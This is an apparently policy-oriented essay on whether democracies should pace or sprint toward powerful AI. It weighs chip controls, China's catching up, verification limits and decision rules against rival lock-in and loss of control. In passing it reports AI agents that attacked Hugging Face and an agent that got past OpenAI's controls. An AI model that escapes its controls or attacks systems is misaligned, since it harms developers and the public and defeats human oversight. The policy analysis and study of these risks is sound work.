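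ChinaTalk also considers a rule under which American companies keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. Holding models back for an extra six months would leave Chinese labs without about six months of models to learn from, so the gap might stay the same or even widen. The rule would protect the public from dangerous releases but do much less to prevent loss of control, because the models would keep improving inside the companies, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running.

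### How the lead could disappear

Chip controls already leak. Anthropic notes that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asia, which is legal because American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close that gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. If China cut the American advantage in computing power from 16-fold to four-fold, the part of the lead that comes from it would halve, to about six and a half months. If America slowed down, it would also need the controls to work for longer, perhaps beyond the few years Amodei expects.

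Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power and the United States did not. If the leading Chinese lab has half of the country's computing power and the government gave it the rest, the leading American lab's advantage in computing power would fall from 3.5-fold to 1.75-fold, and its research would be only about 1.3 times as fast as the Chinese lab's. If the leading Chinese lab has just a quarter now, pooling would put it slightly ahead of the leading American lab in computing power. The United States could pool its resources in response, but a single national project would remove the competition between companies that protects against a coup.

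Americans might also misjudge the lead. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers pacing to a pause. A Chinese lab could keep a strong model secret, as American labs do. The AI Futures Project answers that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance looked imminent. That works if the warning comes early and companies can restart quickly. But if AI has begun to double its abilities every month or two, noticing a few months late could erase the whole lead.

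Racing does not remove these dangers, and theft makes some of them worse. Parrack and the AI Futures Project both argue that American labs cannot yet keep out a determined state. A country that slowed its research while quickly improving its security might end up with a larger lead over China than one that raced.

### The case against slowing down

Kumari reports that Trump opposed a slowdown because the United States had to keep its lead. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, his former adviser Sacks has put that lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". This is a serious argument if a decisive advantage exists, because a misjudged slowdown could be impossible to undo. But it depends on China gaining a full month for each month the United States delays, which would happen only if China makes all its progress on its own.

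Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks Amodei's plan threatens two ways to win the AI race: reaching superintelligence first and owning the free models that everyone else builds on. Anyone can download and change open-weight models, so no one could recall them if they proved dangerous. Rules requiring that someone be able to recall a model would therefore hurt American open-weight models. China already leads in open-weight models. People downloaded Qwen, a Chinese family of models, three billion times in six months, and poorer countries are coming to rely on Chinese technology.

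Leavy is right that recall conflicts with open models. But popular free models bring commercial and diplomatic influence, which is far less than permanent rule. They also don't have to be the best models, so a country could slow frontier work and still give away good older ones.

Another objection is about who gains from the rules. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that they would burden newcomers and protect established companies such as Anthropic. It also says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture a billion dollars over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator that depends on a client for that much money has a reason to be lenient. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but asks why the industry should police itself when Amodei, who is proposing the rules,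 runs the company that is winning. Both objections are good reasons for governments to choose and pay the evaluators, but weaker reasons to race.

Pacing may also set democracies back less than opponents assume. In 2025 Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that the safety rules campaigners were actually asking for would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. Parrack compares pacing to runners saving their strength in a long race. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, so a steadier pace that avoided them might be no slower overall. But a handful of setbacks at one company cannot establish this, and part of OpenAI's delay may have been necessary for learning how its models fail.

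### Would anyone spend the lead on safety?

People who distrust the companies doubt that a lead would ever be used for safety. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models had trailed American ones on every serious measure for a year, yet people kept saying that China was catching up. They cited one Chinese strength after another, including engineers, data and electricity. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it cannot turn that power into AI without enough advanced chips. If any Chinese strength counts as a reason to keep going, no lead will be large enough to allow a slowdown.

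Anthropic's policy lends some weight to this suspicion. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change has a rationale, since a careful company that stops while a careless one continues may lose its influence and make nobody safer. But the new condition may never be met, because the leading companies are so close together.

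Events that summer were more encouraging. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after another agent got past its controls. Both companies paused work even though neither had a comfortable lead over the other, so competition did not make pausing impossible.

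These pauses were very different from pacing. The companies stopped after something had gone wrong, decided themselves when to restart, and mostly stopped for weeks, while Amodei wants a year or two. Anthropic argues that a close race makes companies release models before testing them properly and makes governments afraid to regulate. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that a large lead would encourage care, since people might then feel safe enough to keep building. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. A law would be more reliable than either company's judgement, but Trump has refused to slow down, and Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, thought Congress was unlikely to act in time.

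### What inspectors could check

An agreement with China could provide far more time than a lead can. The AI Futures Project thinks international limits might last for years, perhaps decades. A report described in Axios' *First look* (2026) recommends that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade. Such a deal needs limits that outsiders can check. The AI Futures Project suggests several such limits for American companies and thinks much the same ones could later apply abroad.

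| Limit | What auditors would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% of computing power serves outside customers | Whether the customers are real, and whether the company trains on their data | A customer could secretly do research work for the company |
| At least 25% goes to safety research | Whether the company publishes its code and results | Safety research can also make models more capable |
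| Only models at least nine months old help with AI research | What tasks the newest models are doing | Auditors must decide what counts as research |
| The risk of catastrophe stays below a set level | Estimates by independent assessors | Companies may put pressure on assessors, and governments may abuse the rules |

The number of chips and what they are doing are the easiest things to check. Judging whether a research project will make AI safer or merely more capable is much harder, so the forecasters would start by requiring companies to publish the work, which removes most of the reason to cheat. Inspecting chips would not stop people from thinking of more efficient methods, which would let every permitted computer do more.

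Foreign inspectors, unlike auditors inside an American company, cannot rely on the local government to punish obstruction, and that government can tamper with equipment in its own data centres. The AI Futures Project therefore wants sturdier hardware checks between countries, such as monitors on the network cables that connect the chips. Leicht and Singer call the science of verification "nascent" and say nobody yet knows what is technically possible. Even perfect monitors would miss "dark compute", the chips that a country never declared. A treaty could also leave huge numbers of chips idle or doing harmless work, and if it collapsed, either side could turn them all to research at once.

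Beijing has not shown much interest. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as fearmongering, and that the state-run newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Singer thinks this may change if Chinese companies start to see dangerous behaviour in their own models. They may not be looking very hard, since Anthropic notes that in 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results.

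Amodei's terms make agreement harder, because he wants China to accept limits while the democracies keep their lead as large as possible. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently second, and that the United States must therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Easing the chip controls would be an obvious concession. But the controls also limit how many chips China could hide, so easing them would make it harder for the United States to check that China was keeping the deal.

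## What do the decision rules recommend once every disaster is counted?

A government deciding how fast to build powerful AI faces rival lock-in, loss of control and domestic entrenchment all at once, and the best protection against one may be the worst against another. The table below compares a sprint, pacing, and holding back alone, which means slowing down a great deal with no attempt to keep a lead and no matching promise from the rival. The scores run from 0 to 100 and are made up for illustration.

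| | A. Determined rival | B. Control is hard | C. Weak checks at home | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 80 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 55 |
| Pace | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Hold back alone | 5 | 55 | 50 | 5 | 75 |

In circumstance A, engineers can control powerful AI fairly easily, courts and elections at home are strong, and the rival sprints. If the democracy also sprints, it wins safely, but the victory is imperfect because racing is dangerous. Pacing keeps a smaller lead, and holding back alone ends in rival lock-in, which scores 5.

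In circumstance B, powerful AI is hard to control. A sprint leads to loss of control, which scores 0, while the slower options give engineers time to notice the problem and perhaps solve it. In circumstance C, engineers can control the AI, but a leader could use it to escape courts and elections. A sprint would probably give the leader the AI before legal limits were in place, while slower development would leave time to pass them.

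The rules assume that the democracies' choice does not affect the circumstances, so the rival in circumstance A must be one that would sprint whatever the democracies did. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, set aside cases in which a decision makes the future it was designed for more likely.

### What the rules pick

According to Dominitz and Manski (2025), *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, nearly all decision theorists agree that the first step is to discard any option that another matches or beats in every circumstance. That step favoured racing when rival lock-in was the only disaster counted. With every disaster counted, it eliminates nothing, because sprinting is best against a determined rival, holding back is best if AI is hard to control, and pacing is best if checks at home are weak.

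Under maximin, the democracies pace, because the worst outcome of pacing scores 50, compared with 5 for holding back and 0 for a sprint. They also pace under minimax regret. Pacing falls short of the best option by at most 20 points, in circumstance A, where a sprint would have scored 80. A sprint falls short by 55 if control is hard, and holding back by 75 against a determined rival. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that the two rules agree only in special cases.

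Sprinting scores 20 points more than pacing in circumstance A and 50 points fewer in both B and C. If p is the probability of A, sprinting has the higher expected value when 20p > 50(1 − p), which is when p is above about 71 per cent, however the remaining probability is divided between B and C. Holding back alone is best only if control is very likely to be hard, with a probability above about 92 per cent if A is the only alternative.

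Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that control is easy and, if it is, an 80 per cent chance that institutions at home are strong enough. The probability of A is then at most 64 per cent, even if the rival is certain to sprint, so pacing is the better choice. If both chances are 90 per cent, the probability of A could be as high as 81 per cent, and a sprint could be better. So a fairly small difference in optimism can reverse the recommendation.

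The evidence does not support near-certainty that AI will be easy to control or that it will be hard. In a 2023 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. An AI that seeks power might still fail to get it, so this is not an estimate of the probability of losing control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates most components of a loss of control as only weakly plausible, but argues that the uncertainty is large enough to need sustained attention.

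### If pacing gives up the lead

Opponents of a slowdown would object most to the score of 60 for pacing against a determined rival. Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks only whether the United States can do it without losing its lead, which amounts to asking whether the 60 is right. If it is wrong, and a country that paces loses its lead and ends up under rival lock-in, pacing scores 5 in circumstance A, the same as holding back.

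Under minimax regret, the democracies now sprint, because pacing could fall short of the best option by 75 points, while a sprint still falls short by 55 at most. The probability of A above which a sprint beats pacing on expected value drops from 71 to 40 per cent, though a sprint must also beat holding back alone, which can raise the threshold to about 42 per cent. If the probabilities of A, B and C are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, sprinting has an expected value of 42 in both versions, but pacing falls from 57 to 29.5.

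Maximin still does not favour a sprint. Pacing and holding back tie with a worst outcome of 5, and a sprint's worst outcome is 0.

A slowdown might also cost part of the lead, as in the next table, where only pacing's score in circumstance A changes.

| Pacing's score against a determined rival | Pacing's largest regret | Choice under minimax regret | A sprint beats pacing on expected value if A is likelier than |
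|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | Pace | 71% |
| 40 | 40 | Pace | 56% |
| 25 | 55 | Pace or sprint | 48% |
| 5 | 75 | Sprint | 40% |

Under minimax regret, pacing is the better choice as long as it scores more than 25 against a determined rival, so it does not need to preserve the whole lead. A slowdown of a few months would probably score that high, given the estimates of how long China would need to catch up, but a slowdown of two years might not. Advocates of pacing should therefore say how long the slowdown would last, because short and long slowdowns are different options with different scores.

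### If rival lock-in is the worst disaster

The table ranks loss of control as slightly worse than rival lock-in, and many advocates of racing would reverse the order. Suppose lock-in scores 0 and loss of control 5. This change alone makes very little difference, because pacing still avoids both disasters and remains the choice under maximin and minimax regret.

The change matters if pacing also gives up the lead. A sprint's worst outcome is then 5, while pacing and holding back can both end in lock-in at 0, so under maximin the democracies should sprint. In this version, the worst-case argument for racing works as its advocates intend, however unlikely a determined rival may be.

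The ranking of the two disasters therefore needs a defence. During the Cold War, some people said "better dead than Red", meaning that they would rather risk nuclear war than live under communism. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials who thought this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. The view has some merit. A regime that could never fall might inflict suffering for centuries, and some fates are worse than death. Loss of control also covers a range of outcomes, and people might recover from the milder ones.

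There are better reasons for ranking loss of control lower. Its worst form is human extinction, which would kill both the rival regime's rulers and the people they would have ruled. People under a tyranny might still have lives worth living, and if the prediction that it would be permanent turned out to be wrong, the survivors could one day be free. An AI that nobody controlled might instead keep some people alive and rule them permanently, which would also be lock-in.

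*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each country's own interests, allows the harm from losing control to exceed everything a country could gain by winning. On the illustrative scale, a country can gain at most 75 points by sprinting against a determined rival. The best available option in circumstance B scores 55, so a country would lose more than 75 points there if loss of control scored below −20. A government that scored it that low would not sprint under minimax regret, even if pacing gave up the lead, because its largest regret from sprinting would exceed 75. A low score also changes the expected values. If loss of control scored −100 and hard control were the only alternative to a determined rival, sprinting would beat pacing in the original table only if the determined rival were more than 88 per cent likely.

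### If the rival may win anyway

Suppose there is a fourth circumstance, D, in which the rival wins and locks in its rule whatever the democracies do. With lock-in ranked lowest, all three options score 0 in D. The worst score for each option is then 0, so maximin ties all three, as it tied the two options when lock-in was the only disaster.

The options also tie if loss of control is ranked as the worst outcome instead of lock-in, provided the rival might build an uncontrollable AI whatever the democracies do. Maximin gives no recommendation whenever every option could lead to the worst-ranked disaster.

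Advocates can break the tie with leximin, a refinement of maximin that compares the second-worst outcomes when the worst are equal, then the third-worst, and so on. If pacing gives up the lead and lock-in is ranked lowest, a sprint's outcomes from worst to best are 0, 5, 10 and 80, and those of pacing are 0, 0, 50 and 60, so leximin recommends sprinting. That recommendation reverses if a sprint can also cause lock-in by producing a powerful model for the rival to steal. Suppose there is a fifth circumstance in which the rival steals the model, and a sprint scores 0 while the slower options score 50. The sprint's outcomes are now 0, 0, 5, 10 and 80, and those of pacing are 0, 0, 50, 50 and 60, so leximin recommends pacing.

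Circumstance D does not affect minimax regret, because the choice makes no difference there and so every option has zero regret. On expected value, whether sprinting beats pacing depends on how likely A is compared with B and C.

| Assumptions | Maximin | Minimax regret | A sprint beats pacing on expected value if A is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | Pace | Pace | 71% |
| Rival lock-in is worst | Pace | Pace | 69–71% |
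| Pacing gives up the lead | Pace or hold back | Sprint | 40% |
| Pacing gives up the lead and lock-in is worst | Sprint | Sprint | 36–38% |
| The same, and the rival may win anyway | Three-way tie | Sprint | 36–38%, leaving D out of the count |

### The conditions for success

For the argument to succeed under maximin, every alternative to a sprint, including pacing, must carry some realistic possibility of rival lock-in. Rival lock-in must also be worse than anything a sprint could cause, including loss of control, war and domestic entrenchment. If domestic entrenchment were just as bad, the options would tie again. The hardest condition to meet is that a sprint must never itself end in rival lock-in, whether through defeat or theft.

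The argument needs weaker assumptions under minimax regret. This rule favors a sprint if the most the democracies could lose by not sprinting is greater than the most they could lose by sprinting, even if a sprint might fail and lock-in is not the worst disaster. If pacing gives up the lead, then on the illustrative scores the rule favors a sprint as long as rival lock-in is less than 25 points better than loss of control. If pacing keeps most of the lead, the argument fails even when lock-in is the worst disaster.

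On expected value, the sprint is better when the probability of a determined rival is more than d / (g + d), where g is the number of points by which a sprint beats pacing against a determined rival and d is the number by which it does worse otherwise. In the original table this threshold is 50 / (20 + 50), or 71 per cent. Advocates can lower it by showing that pacing would lose the lead, which raises g, or by making a sprint safer, which lowers d. But much of the work of making a sprint safer takes time, so doing that work means pacing.

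Someone should favour a sprint on expected value if they believe that the rival will sprint regardless, that even a short slowdown would lose the lead, and that control will probably be easy. These are factual claims, and they are not true just because rival lock-in would be terrible.

### Faults in the rules

Under maximin, a trivial difference between bad outcomes can decide the choice. Sunstein compares an option whose best outcome is 10 and worst is −5 with another whose best is 15 and worst is −6. Maximin requires choosing the first, although people might care a great deal about the extra 5 points in the best case and hardly at all about the 1 point in the worst. The same problem arises with AI. If pacing gives up the lead, ranking loss of control as slightly better than lock-in, rather than slightly worse, changes the recommendation under maximin, and nobody can measure such a small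 difference between two catastrophes.

Maximin also ignores likelihood. Suppose that pacing gives up the lead, lock-in is the worst disaster, and there is a 99 per cent chance that control is hard and a 1 per cent chance of facing a determined rival instead. A sprint has an expected value of about 6 and pacing about 50, yet under maximin the democracies should sprint into almost certain loss of control. Economists made a similar objection to Rawls. Sunstein replies that examples with stated probabilities are unfair because the rule is meant for cases where the probabilities are unknown. But a government could not use that defence if it knew even roughly that control was likely to be hard.

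Minimax regret avoids the trivial-difference problem because it ignores a disaster that is about equally bad under every option. Planners use it for this reason. Anderson and Zachary give the example of Britain's electricity grid operator, which applies it every year to decide which network projects to begin. They also tested it against the cost version of maximin on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios. The average cost was 0.329 under minimax regret and 0.343 under maximin. This advantage is small and depends on equal probabilities, the kind of assumption people use these rules to avoid.

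A more serious fault of minimising regret is that adding an option can change the ranking of the others. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes this as well known. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player who minimises regret is indifferent between three of her four moves. If one of those three is removed, she prefers one of the remaining two to the other.

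The same thing can happen in the choice about AI. Suppose pacing scores 35 against a determined rival, so that its largest regret is 45 and the democracies pace. An official then proposes a crash programme that would seize every chip in the country and put them all into one project. It scores 95 against a determined rival and 0 in the other two circumstances. The largest regret for pacing rises to 60, because the best available score against a determined rival is now 95. The crash programme's largest regret is also 60, and the sprint's is still 55. The democracies therefore switch to sprinting, even though the only change is the addition of an option they reject.

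Critics of racing could use the same trick. If pacing gives up the lead, the rule picks a sprint. Critics could then propose a treaty that scores 90 if control is hard, 60 if checks at home are weak and 0 against a determined rival. The sprint's largest regret would rise to 90 and the treaty's would be 80, so pacing and holding back would tie for the smallest at 75. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms can game the rule this way when a planner is choosing between their projects. In AI policy, companies with a stake in the result could do the same by helping to write the list of options.

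Defenders of minimax regret can reply that regret depends on what was possible, so a new option should affect it. Anderson and Zachary describe a set of principles under which a new option may change the choice only if it is better than every existing option in some circumstance. This prevents some manipulation, but the crash programme and the treaty both meet this condition. The best protection is to admit only options that the government could carry out. Comparing options in pairs does not help, because minimax regret can then lead a planner to prefer y to x, z to y, and x to z.

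Both rules also depend on how people divide up the circumstances. Suppose a government thinks pacing has an even chance of keeping the lead against a determined rival. If it averaged the two results, pacing would score 32.5 and have a largest regret of 47.5, so the government would pace. If it split circumstance A in two, with pacing scoring 60 in one half and 5 in the other, the largest regret would be 75 and the government would sprint, even though its beliefs were the same. Under maximin, it would pace if it averaged the results, but pacing would tie with holding back if it split them.

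Splitting the circumstances this way helps advocates of racing, and anyone who accepts that pacing might lose the lead can do it. Critics can answer by splitting circumstance B. In one half, a little more time would solve the control problem, so pacing would score 80 and a sprint 0. A sprint's largest regret would then rise to 80, and the government would no longer sprint. Anderson and Zachary say of such rules that planners who avoid choosing arbitrary probabilities may end up choosing arbitrary scenarios instead. Dominitz and Manski add that the list of circumstances must be complete before the analysis begins, so none of these rules can protect a government from a danger it has not thought of.

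Anderson and Zachary also discuss a compromise, in which planners use a range of probabilities and compare each option's worst expected value within it. Suppose that pacing gives up the lead and a government knows only that the chance of a determined rival is between 20 and 60 per cent. The sprint's worst expected value is 16, when that chance is 20 per cent and control is hard in every other case. The worst for pacing and for holding back is 23, when the chance is 60 per cent, so the government should not sprint. If it could narrow the range to between 40 and 60 per cent, the sprint's worst expected value would rise to 32, and it should sprint. Adding an option never changes how this method ranks the others, as *Choice Structures in Games* notes. But the government has to defend its range, and people who disagree about the race will also disagree about the range.
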